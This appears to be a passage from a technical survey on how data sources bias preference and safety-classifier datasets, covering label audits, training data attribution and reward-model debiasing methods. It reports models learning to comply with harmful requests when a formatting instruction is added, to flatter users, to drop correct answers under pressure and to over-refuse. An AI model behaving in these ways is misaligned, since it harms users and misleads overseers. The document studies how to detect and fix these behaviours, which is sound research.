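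The descriptions cover only part of what predicts the labels. Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. A feature that predicts a choice may not have caused it, but a reward model can learn the feature either way.

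The method found labels that matter for training. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels on the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Reversing these labels raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing gives 25 percent) and did not clearly change its other scores.

Movva and colleagues found that embedding the prompt together with the answer predicted people's choices no better than embedding the answer alone. They suggest that answers often repeat the important details of the request. If so, the answer-without-prompt baseline can do well without exploiting an artifact.

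Language models can also write the descriptions directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles, which can reveal annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with the autoencoder method.

A different kind of audit searches for wrong labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model one labeled example and measures how much the model's probability for a similar example's label changes. Large changes point to possible contradictions. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, a language-model judge confirmed 18 of 70 flagged pairs as contradictory, compared with 4 of 70 in a control sample. This search could easily miss a source artifact, because similar examples will support one another if the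 artifact consistently predicts their labels.

### Recording how each label came about

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, propose storing the judgments that lead to each preference label. In their system, a language model notes the topic of a prompt and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it requests step-by-step instructions. It also answers four questions about each response, including whether it is a refusal. Eight written rules convert these notes into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

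1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one. If the verdicts tie or no rule applies to a response, the pair gets no label.

One prompt asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements by lawyers. The system classed the topic as benign, one response as informative and the other as a refusal. The rules therefore ranked the first response, as helpful compliance, above the second, as unjustified refusal. Someone who disagrees with the label can say whether the mistake is in the topic, the description of a response or the ranking. An ordinary judge model gives only a verdict and perhaps a rationale.

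Of 481 candidate pairs, 465 received a label. Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels from the stored notes without calling the language model again. This confirms that the records match the dataset, but not that the notes are correct. On a separate set of 200 prompts, the language model recorded 43 times that a prompt requested steps when most human raters said it did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. Under the rules, this error can give a helpful answer on a sensitive topic the label "harmful compliance". Lyu and Rahmani did not check the notes about the responses against human judgment.

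The records also make some blind baselines easy to compute. In 375 of the 465 pairs, a response that did not refuse beat an unjustified refusal. In the other 90, a justified refusal beat harmful compliance. A rule that always chooses the response that doesn't refuse would therefore match 81 percent of the labels without using the prompt. A model trained on these pairs could lower its loss by refusing less often in general.

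A record of how each example was derived can also show which examples are missing. For 8 of the 200 prompts, the language model wrote refusals or messages of support instead of usable notes. All 8 were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. This did not happen with any of the training prompts, but a larger dataset could lose many of its most sensitive examples this way.

A derivation explains why a response won but not where it came from, so the source has to be recorded separately. In this study, one model wrote all the responses under instructions to be direct, cautious or strongly restrictive. The instruction is therefore the source, and a builder would need to count how many winning and losing responses came from each instruction.

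### What the audits can miss

Many public datasets are mixtures whose makers did not record where each example came from. Without those records, nobody can make a label-by-source table or train a source classifier. Researchers can recover some origins by matching the texts against known public collections, and they can still run blind baselines.

Simple baselines can't detect some artifacts. For example, a word-count classifier ignores the order of an answer's arguments, but a large language model can learn to recognize it. A stronger blind predictor would find more such cues, but also more of the intended concept. If a fine-tuned language model predicts people's preferences from the answers alone, it may have detected the generator's habits or the quality of the answers. Membership inference avoids this problem because text from a fair split contains no information about membership, but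 most training data has no such guarantee.

Leave-one-source-out tests, described earlier, measure how well a detector handles a new source, but they require training it first.

A dataset is hardest to check when source and concept are truly linked. If experts write the chosen answers because they know more than the model that writes the rejected ones, every audit will show a strong asymmetry, and part of it will be a real difference in quality. To separate quality from source, a builder needs examples where the two don't match, such as wrong answers by experts and correct answers by the model.

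## Tracing a learned behavior back to a data source

Developers sometimes discover a problem in a dataset only after training, when the model does something they did not want. They then need to find out which examples taught the behavior, and whether those examples share a source. The direct way to measure one example's effect is to leave it out, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 378,000 preference pairs would take 378,000 additional training runs. *Training data attribution* takes less computation. Researchers estimate every example's influence from one or two trained models, then retrain a few times to check the estimates.

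### A harmful behavior in OLMo 2

In 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire traced an unwanted behavior in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to its preference data. Their paper, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, reports that the model refused certain harmful requests before DPO but complied afterward if the requests included a formatting instruction. For example, both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the researchers added "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 samples. The researchers found the same pattern across 120 prompts from real chat logs, and it was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

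To find the pairs responsible, they compared the change in the model's answers with the difference between the two answers in each pair:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept the 150 that drew a harmful answer only from the later version, and only with a formatting instruction.
2. They ran both versions' answers to each request through the earlier version and averaged its activations over each answer. Subtracting the earlier version's average from the later one's gave a difference for each request, and the mean of the 150 differences is the *behavior vector*.
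3. For each preference pair, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one.
4. They ranked all the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the behavior vector.

A difference of averages can capture writing style as well as the behavior, so the researchers tested the behavior vector by adding it to the earlier version's activations. This made that version comply with harmful requests, but again only when a formatting instruction was present.

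### Why activations can stand in for gradients

The standard estimate of an example's influence comes from calculus. If φ measures the behavior, *L*(*z*) is the training loss on example *z*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, then giving *z* slightly more weight changes φ in proportion to

−∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Both gradients cover all of the model's weights, so computing them takes a lot of compute. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive a version that takes less compute, for a behavior that corresponds to a direction *v* in the activations. They replace *H* with the identity matrix and ignore how the effect of the weights on the activations varies from text to text. This leaves the inner product of *v* with the gradient with respect to the activations. They approximate that gradient by the difference between the activations for the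 training answer and those for the answer the model would have given. Goodfire's version uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own.

For 1,000 examples, the full influence calculation took 1,161 seconds and the activation difference took 142. The activation difference is faster because it relies on a chain of rough approximations, so only retraining can show whether its ranking is any good.

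### What happened after retraining

Goodfire's researchers edited the 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated DPO from the earlier version each time.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63 |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78 |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84 |

Removing the top-ranked pairs did not noticeably affect scores on math or instruction following. Swapping their labels slightly lowered the math score, and both edits slightly increased over-refusal.

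The researchers also tried ranking the pairs with gradients and with a GPT-5-mini judge, which scored how much more toxic each chosen answer was than the rejected one. The activation ranking reduced the behavior more than either alternative when they removed 30,000 pairs, but less than both when they removed the smallest number. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

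These prices leave out the cost of finding the 150 requests. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each version to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million answers. The judge ranking required only 756,000 scores. If the answers were equally long in both cases, scoring the 3.2 million would cost about $2,100. The gradient method also used the 150 requests. The judge ranking did not require them, so it may be the cheapest option for someone investigating a single behavior.

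### Bad labels or source artifacts

The 84 percent reduction may have a simpler explanation than the four models' answers being especially harmful, because of how Goodfire chose those models. A pool of 20 models wrote the answers, and GPT-4o graded them. The best answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. For each model, Goodfire calculated what share of its chosen answers were in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then dropped the four models with the highest shares.

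In all five top-ranked pairs that the researchers describe, the chosen answer complies with a crude, sexual or insulting request and the rejected answer refuses. A model therefore gets a high share when its compliant answers to such requests are chosen over refusals. Removing models with high shares removes many pairs that directly teach compliance, whether or not those models have a recognizable writing style.

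The researchers suggest that the top-ranked pairs are systematically mislabeled. GPT-4o's grades were at least inconsistent. In all five of the lowest-ranked pairs, it graded the refusal higher, and in one of these the other response was a harmless sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Whether some of the top labels are wrong depends on the developer's policy. For example, one label favors a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and a developer who wants the model to refuse such requests would call that label wrong.

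The success of the label swap does not rule out a source artifact. Swapping a pair's labels marks the whole complying answer as rejected, including any stock phrases or formatting its author used.

The edits also removed different amounts of data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, dropping four of them would remove about 37 percent of the pairs, or 139,000, more than four times as many as the filter removed. With so much less preference training, the model might have stayed closer to the earlier version, which refused. The four models also differed between rankings, which makes it harder to attribute the behavior to any particular model.

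Three more training runs would help separate these explanations:

- *Change the content but keep the author.* In the pairs where the chosen answer complies with a harmful request, have its author write a refusal instead. If the model then refuses, the harmful answers taught the behavior.
- *Keep the harmful answers but remove the rest of the source.* Drop the four models' answers to harmless requests only. If compliance falls, their general habits contributed.
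- *Drop four random models.* If this works nearly as well, the loss of data explains much of the 84 percent.

The first two runs need a control that removes or rewrites the same number of random pairs.

### When the responsible examples are easy to find

Goodfire later found similar pairs in the preference data for Olmo 3. The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts before training, using a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that differ most between chosen and rejected answers. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, this revealed pairs whose chosen answers complied with harmful requests framed as fiction. Correcting for these pairs kept the benefits of DPO without the loss of safety. The same corrections only partly reduced two other side effects, invented web links and flattery in response to nonsensical physics questions.

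The method that worked on OLMo 2 failed completely on Olmo 3's habit of abandoning correct answers under pressure. Blank and colleagues built a behavior vector for the habit in the same way and removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, but the habit did not weaken. Almost none of the pairs show it openly, and about 75,000 random pairs from the half written by the two fixed Qwen models were enough to produce it at full strength. Because the signal is spread so evenly, removing almost any 60,000 pairs would leave the habit in place.

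Changing the source models did reveal the cause. Besides the reversed-label experiment described earlier, Blank and colleagues replaced the judged answers in Tülu 3's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, keeping the same prompts. The original data had slightly reduced the habit, but the new data more than doubled it. No ranking of individual pairs could have shown this, because the harm came from the contrast between the two models across the whole dataset.

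Filtering can also fail because the model learned the behavior earlier. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviors that became more common when they fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 example answers. They ranked the examples with a judge, a probe, activations and gradients, then removed the top 10 or 25 percent. Only refusal fell clearly more than it did when they removed examples at random. Removing 10 percent of the examples did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings are valid, although only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained such wording. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors, but not refusal. They suspect that the model had already learned most of the behaviors, and that any training as an assistant brings them out.

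Their rankings did work when one source caused all of the harmful behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the trained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7 percent of the time. Removing a random half of the mixture lowered this to 13.9 percent. Removing the highest-ranked half lowered it to 12.2 percent with the gradient ranking, 6.1 percent with the activation ranking and zero with the judge's ranking. Using source labels to remove the financial examples also lowered it to zero, so a record of each example's source would have made attribution unnecessary.

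Refusal was the only behavior that these filters clearly changed, and Goodfire's OLMo 2 study is also about refusal. The study's success may therefore be weak evidence of how well the method works for other behaviors.

### Tracing a habit to one component dataset

When training data combines many smaller datasets, an incidental feature of one dataset can trigger the behavior a model learned from it in situations where that behavior is wrong. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes in Tülu 3 back to the training data. A language model first describes every training prompt and every answer with ten short phrases each. Given a bad answer, the method then finds training answers with the same fault and counts which phrases recur in the descriptions of their prompts.

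Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. The method linked this behavior to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one coding dataset. This concentration is clearly an artifact of the source, but so far its link to the unrequested code is only a correlation.

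The researchers traced another habit by retraining the model. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denies that he invented it. One dataset, coconot, teaches the model to challenge false premises, and about 250 of its prompts ask when somebody invented something they didn't. Removing these prompts or adding correctly answered questions about real inventions made the model less likely to reject true inventions. Removing all of coconot lowered the rate further. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90 percent of the false claims. Adding questions helped even with every coconot example still in the data, so the problem was that the model had seen this kind of question almost only with false premises, rather than coconot itself.

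### Brand preferences and the judge's taste

Labels and answers can come from different sources, as when a judge ranks answers by other models. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asks whether a judge's own preferences can pass to a student trained on its labels. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually said Nike, but when asked to recommend some and pick one, they usually chose Brooks. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand for 26 of the 42 kinds of product.

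Parikh then followed three open models through their training stages. Each model had to choose from a short list that included both brands. DPO raised the probability of choosing the commonly picked brand over the commonly named one by 24 percentage points in Olmo 3 7B, 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B and 11 in Tülu 3 8B. The change in Olmo 3 7B is less certain because DPO barely affected the picks when Parikh sampled them from the model's own lists.

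These brands rarely appear in the preference data. Parikh searched Olmo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for recommendation requests in the 26 categories. The chosen answer named the commonly picked brand first in three cases, and the rejected answer did so in one. In OLMo 2, the top-ranked pairs explicitly showed the unwanted behavior, but Olmo 3's data has almost no such pairs to rank.

Parikh suspects that the brand preferences came from the models that judged the answers. GPT-4o rated all of Tülu 3's answers, and DPO moved Tülu 3's picks 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14. Parikh had to identify those brands using the current GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version that did the rating. A similar test on the two Olmo models found no clear movement toward the brands Qwen3-32B recommends.

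The Tülu 3 result is weak evidence of a judge's influence because models from different companies tend to pick the same brands. A move toward GPT-4o's favorites may be a move toward what most models recommend, including those that wrote the answers. Comparing Tülu 3's picks with the favorites of a model that had no part in its data would help check this. A direct test would be to relabel the same answers using a judge that favors different brands, then repeat DPO. If the retrained model's brand preferences shifted toward the new judge's, the labels must have caused the shift. Parikh did not retrain any model.

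### What retraining adds and what it costs

A high similarity score shows that a training example resembles a behavior, but the example may not have contributed to it. Retraining without the example, or with its label or author changed, shows whether it did. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and the model then gave harmful answers to about 45 percent of a broader set of questions. Removing the 20 percent of examples that a guard model rated most harmful did not significantly change this rate. Removing the 20 percent with the highest gradient-based influence scores lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent.

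Removing the same amount of data at random barely changed the rate, so the smaller dataset can't explain these effects. Paulo and colleagues also trained 12 models for each filter, with different starting weights and data orders, which makes a five-point difference much more credible than it would be from one run. The scores worked best for the model used to compute them, so a list of harmful examples for one student may not work well for another.

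Even a well-controlled retraining experiment measures only the effect of the specific edit researchers made to the training data. Removing a source removes its topics, style, mistakes and labels together, so finding out which of them mattered takes another training run for each.

The retraining runs are the main expense. Rosser and Lee spent more on them than on all their attribution methods, although they trained only a small set of added parameters on 1 percent of the original dataset. Outside researchers also need the training data, the recipe and a copy of the model saved before the stage they want to test. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops Olmo, publishes all three, which is why so many of these experiments use its models. For most commercial models, only the developer can run the test.

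## Making the classes differ only in the concept

When an audit shows that an example's source predicts its label, the most direct fix is to collect the kinds of examples the dataset lacks. If that is impractical, builders can edit the examples they have or change the training method.

### Drawing both labels from every source

One example is the detector whose harmful training prompts come from a red-team collection and whose benign ones are office emails. The table shows how its builders could turn this dataset into a *crossed design*, in which every source supplies both labels. The last column gives invented average scores for a detector trained on the original data, where positive means "harmful".

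| Kind of prompt | Original dataset | Crossed dataset | Original detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, red-team style | 4,000 | 2,000 | +5 |
| Benign, red-team style | 0 | 2,000 | +3 |
| Harmful email | 0 | 2,000 | −3 |
| Benign email | 4,000 | 2,000 | −5 |

The original dataset has only the top and bottom rows, whose scores are 10 points apart, so the builders can't tell how much of the gap comes from harm and how much from format. With all four rows, they can compare harmful and benign prompts in the same format. The difference is 2 points in both red-team style and email, so harm accounts for 2 of the 10 points and format for the other 8. With a threshold at zero, this detector classifies typical prompts of both original kinds correctly and misclassifies those of both new kinds.

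Retraining uses the crossed dataset, in which format alone predicts the label no better than guessing. Adding fewer prompts helps less. With 200 prompts in each new row and 3,800 in each old one, format still predicts 95 percent of the labels.

The new examples can introduce another difference between the classes. If a language model writes the harmful emails and office workers wrote the benign ones, machine-written text predicts harm among the emails. Devbunova's crossed prompts had a similar weakness, because all the ordinary ones began as ShareGPT messages.

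WildJailbreak, which the institute Ai2 released in June 2024, is an early example of crossed safety data. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, it has 262,000 synthetic prompt-answer pairs. Both the harmful and the benign prompts include plain ones and adversarial ones, which use the elaborate phrasing of a jailbreak, so this phrasing appears with both labels. Dziri (2024) explains in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* that the adversarial prompts combine tactics from a set of 105,000 that people had used in real conversations. Crossing harm with phrasing doesn't balance other properties, such as topic, and each yes-or-no property added doubles the number of cells, so five such properties and a label make 64.

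### Using sources with different mixes

Sources often supply both labels in unequal proportions. *Invariant risk minimization* is a training method that uses such differences to find unreliable cues. Suppose a word points to the correct label 70 percent of the time in one source and 90 percent in another. Its ideal weight is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in one and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight suits both. A cue that is equally reliable everywhere has the same ideal weight in every source. The method minimizes

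Σ_e [*R*_e(*s*) + *λ* (d*R*_e(*w* · *s*)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²],

where *R*_e is the average loss on source *e*, *s* is the model's score and *w* multiplies all the scores. The derivative is zero when slightly stretching or shrinking the scores would not reduce the loss on that source. The constant *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Invariant training doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance, but the shortcut's reliability must vary between training sources. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three text datasets in three ways. In one experiment on book reviews, they inserted words that matched the label 70 percent of the time in one training source, 90 percent in the other, and never in the test data. Ordinary training classified 11.7 percent of the test reviews correctly, and invariant training 67.2 percent.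 Across the nine experiments, invariant training scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ordinary training when the shortcut reversed in the test data, and 2.2 to 11.7 points lower when it did not.

These conditions were favorable because the researchers controlled how the shortcut varied and trained only a linear layer on fixed text embeddings. They also cite earlier studies that found little benefit with naturally occurring sources. When the shortcut is equally reliable in both sources, the method cannot detect it and reduces to ordinary training.

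The method also can't make up for missing combinations of source and label. If every source has only one label, a detector that recognizes the source and gives extreme scores has almost no loss on any source. Its penalty is also close to zero, so minimizing the objective doesn't rule out this shortcut.

### Changing one property at a time

A *minimal pair* is two examples that differ in a single property, such as a harmful request and a harmless one worded the same except for the object. Topic, length and format can't predict the label because they are the same in both examples.

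If a language model always edits the example from the same class, its phrasing can become a source artifact, as with the keyword replacements described earlier. The builder can avoid this by making half of the pairs by removing harm from harmful prompts and the other half by adding harm to harmless ones, so that edited text is equally common in both classes. Someone has to check the labels afterward, because an edit can fail to change the intended property or change another one too.

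Edits can also change the artifact and keep the concept fixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests such a method on images. An image generator changes each picture just enough to flip a biased classifier's decision, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the edit must have altered something irrelevant, so the new picture is added to the training set with the original label. These pictures tend to fill in combinations of class and artifact that have few examples, and the method can work even when those combinations start with none.

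Of the five corrections in the study, this one had the highest average accuracy across the four combinations of class and artifact on six of nine datasets. On simple synthetic squares, it raised accuracy from 51.1 to 94.5 percent. The teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data. A builder with this problem would not have such data, so a person would have to judge the pictures instead.

### Passing both classes through one rewriter

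Rewriting every example with the same language model takes less work than constructing pairs, and it gives both classes a similar vocabulary and layout. Rewriting only one class would add a new difference between them.

Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing a text preserves most of what identifies its source. Summarizing removes more of it but also discards much of what makes an answer good or bad.

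The rewriter can erase real signal even when it keeps the length. It may correct the arithmetic in a wrong solution, soften a threat or fix the odd spelling an attacker used to evade a filter. The old label is then wrong, or the evidence for it is gone. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, raise this objection to training a reward model to score an answer and its paraphrase equally. They add that paraphrases don't vary in the same ways as the answers a reward model scores in use. Even so, adding paraphrase pairs to their training data worked better than using no equal-score pairs.

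A builder can check for both problems by having a judge relabel the rewritten examples and by rerunning the source classifier within each label. A detector trained only on rewritten text may also need its inputs rewritten when it is used.

### Training reward models with mismatched answers

For preference data, an older method creates new comparisons without editing any text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, assume that a preference depends on two quantities. One is a signal *S* of how well each answer serves the prompt, and the other is an artifact *A*, such as length or a stock opening, that depends only on the answers:

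P(answer 1 wins) = σ(*β*_S *S* + *β*_A *A* + constant).

If *A* always equals *kS* plus a constant, the data determine only the sum *β*_S + *kβ*_A. A reward model that uses the signal then fits the data as well as one that uses the artifact, however many pairs there are.

The remedy is to borrow answers from other prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to bake bread and another how to file taxes. The method labels pairs of answers to the bread prompt by three rules:

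- If both answers were written for the bread prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one was, it wins.
- If neither was, they tie.

Borrowing both answers from each of two other prompts gives 14 new comparisons per original pair. In eight of them, one of the prompt's own answers beats a borrowed one. Half the winners and half the losers in these eight were originally chosen answers, so a habit such as using headings is equally common in both groups. A rule that finds the original winner 75 percent of the time by looking for headings is right only 50 percent of the time on the eight new pairs, and about 53 percent of the time over all nine pairs with a winner. This works for any habit that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has identified it.

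However, a reward model can satisfy all three rules and keep the shortcut. For example, it could give every off-topic answer a score of 0, and every on-topic answer a score of 10 plus a bonus for headings. On-topic answers would then score higher than borrowed ones, borrowed ones would tie with each other, and the original pairs would still be ranked by headings. The new pairs train the model to reward relevance, but most of the original rejected answers are already relevant.

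Liu and colleagues' tests suggest that training doesn't usually lead to that result. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the chosen answers in the training data, then had reward models pick from candidates that sometimes began with the same phrase. The model trained with mismatched answers picked candidates with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a separate team, also calls the approach effective.

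On RewardBench, mismatched training raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's average from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Its score rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in math and code. Alternatively, the ordinary model's reasoning score may have been inflated, since RewardBench's math pairs compare human solutions with incorrect ones from GPT-4.

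They also used each reward model to label answers for DPO. The language model trained with the mismatched version won 52.5 percent of comparisons against GPT-4 after a correction for length, compared with 33.5 percent for the ordinary version. Its answers were shorter, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Leaving out the ties barely changed these results.

### Training reward models with causal rubrics

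Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, is designed to teach both what makes an answer good and what to ignore. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites weaker answers to improve one quality and stronger answers to make one worse. Each improved version is ranked above its original, and each original above its worsened version, so edited text appears among both the preferred and the rejected answers.

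Improving clarity may also make an answer longer. To separate the two, the method places pairs of answers, including the edited ones, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If Δ is the difference between two answers' scores, the loss is

−Σ log σ(Δ) over pairs with a winner − (*λ*/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)] over ties.

A tie contributes least when Δ is zero. The researchers set *λ* to 1 and kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain.

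The table shows average RewardBench scores for reward models trained on UltraFeedback. A pairwise model takes both answers as input together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

| Base model and type | Ordinary training (%) | Mismatched answers (%) | Causal rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
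| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

The rubrics had the highest average in every row. Their advantage over mismatched answers was largest on safety, at 6.5 to 12.4 points, but they did worse on difficult chat comparisons in three of the six rows. On the altered inputs of reWordBench, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model lost 19.8 percent of its accuracy, compared with 21.5 percent for the one trained with mismatched answers.

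Builders don't need to name any artifact, but they have to trust a language model to name the components of quality. Any component it leaves out gets no targeted examples. The editing model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could also have passed on some of its own judgment through the edits. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the editing, the RewardBench average was 85.2 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for mismatched answers in that comparison, so the method doesn't depend entirely on a very capable editor.

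The theory behind it needs the stronger assumption that changing a quality never changes an artifact. The researchers acknowledge that real edits violate this assumption, which is partly why they added the unrelated-question ties. Those ties leave the same gap as before, because a reward model can ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

### Penalizing shortcuts that someone has named

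Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, take the opposite approach and measure the suspected shortcuts. Their method, PRISM, gives each answer a score *f*_j for every shortcut *j*. Simple counts measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. The loss for a batch of pairs is the average of

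−log σ(Δ − *λ*₁*K*), plus *λ*₂ Σ_j corr(*r*, *f*_j)²,

where *r* is the reward and corr is its correlation with a shortcut score across the batch. The similarity term is

*K* = Σ_j *α*_j exp(−(*f*_j(chosen) − *f*_j(rejected))²/*ω*_j²),

with positive weights *α*_j that sum to 1 and a width *ω*_j for each shortcut. *K* is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut scores and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it gives more influence to pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the label.

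That adjustment is small in practice. Ye and colleagues never set *λ*₁ above 0.1. For a pair with a margin of 1, the largest possible adjustment raises the pair's influence on training by only about 7 percent. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect, although the main results don't separate the effects of the two.

PRISM scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the best competing method on the same Llama model. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0 percent, 0.9 points above the next best, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But it chose correctly in 46.9 percent of RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which pair a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0. One reason for the low score may be that formatting was not among the measured shortcuts.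 A shortcut can also decide particular kinds of comparison even if its correlation with reward is near zero over the whole benchmark.

The list of shortcuts can also include part of the intended concept. Helpfulness is usually one of the main things a reward model should measure, so penalizing its correlation with the reward may remove real signal. Penalizing correlation with length may do the same when good answers need more detail.

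### Reweighting and removing source directions

If every combination of source and label contains some examples, builders can give more weight to those from the rare combinations. Delzer and Bender compared this with other corrections on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumors. They selected the training images so that each hospital's color cast nearly always predicted the label. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hospital and label, for one version of the training set with two scarce combinations and another with one.

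| Correction | Two scarce combinations (%) | One scarce combination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| Retrain the last layer on a small balanced set | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Give more weight to combinations with high loss | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| Remove the hospital direction from the activations | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| Penalize sensitivity to the hospital direction | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| Add edited images | 78.7 | 75.4 |

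No correction was best in both versions, and the two that helped most when two combinations were scarce had no effect when only one was. Scarcity explains some of the difficulty, since the balanced set had only eight images per combination. The uncorrected networks had also memorized their few exceptions. They classified every training image correctly, but as few as 9.2 percent of new images from the worst combination. Giving a memorized example more weight changes little, because its loss is already close to zero. The researchers had only two validation images from each scarce combination, which gave them little basis for choosing settings.

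Removing a source direction from a model's activations also removes part of the concept if the two directions overlap. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, removal leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or 44 percent, of the concept difference. If the classes were 3 standard deviations apart along the concept direction, with equal noise in every direction, the best possible accuracy falls from 93 to 74 percent. Reweighting has the same limit, because a linear classifier that is unaffected by the source can use only the part of the concept direction perpendicular to the source direction.

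The overlap is complete when each source has one label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a projection *P* that hides an unwanted property *z* from every linear classifier while protecting the label *y*. For activations *x*, their two conditions are

*P* Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0 and *P* Cov(*x*, *y*) = Cov(*x*, *y*).

If source and label always coincide, *z* and *y* are the same variable, so the conditions contradict each other and removing the source also removes the label. Holstege and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions under all projections that remove the same directions. Protecting the label's covariance therefore helps only when the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularization.

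A builder can keep most of the concept out of the estimated source direction by comparing sources only on examples with the same label, as with source classifiers. Fomin, whose corrections for prompt detectors failed, could make few such comparisons because most of the pooled datasets had only one label.

A single direction may also not be enough. *HARVE* (2026) estimates several directions from matched pairs, each containing a good answer and an answer that exploits a known weakness. It then removes these directions from the final weight vector that turns a reward model's activations into a score. This made eight reward models more robust without retraining. The builder has to supply examples of each weakness, and so must know the artifacts in advance.

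### When matching is the wrong goal

A source can carry true information about the concept, and removing that information lowers accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues added actors' names to film reviews so that Morgan Freeman's usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. A strong invariance penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names. Its accuracy rose from 57.4 to 67.1 percent on reviews with misleading names but fell from 75.9 to 71.6 percent on unaltered reviews. A milder penalty slightly improved overall accuracy but left most of the sensitivity to names in place.

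A source cue is worth keeping only if its relation to the label is likely enough to last. Suppose a detector that relies on the source is right 90 percent of the time while the relation holds and 50 percent once it breaks, and one that ignores the source is right 80 percent of the time either way. If all errors matter equally, keeping the cue is better only when the relation has more than a 75 percent chance of holding. The chance is unlikely to be that high if an attacker can change the source.

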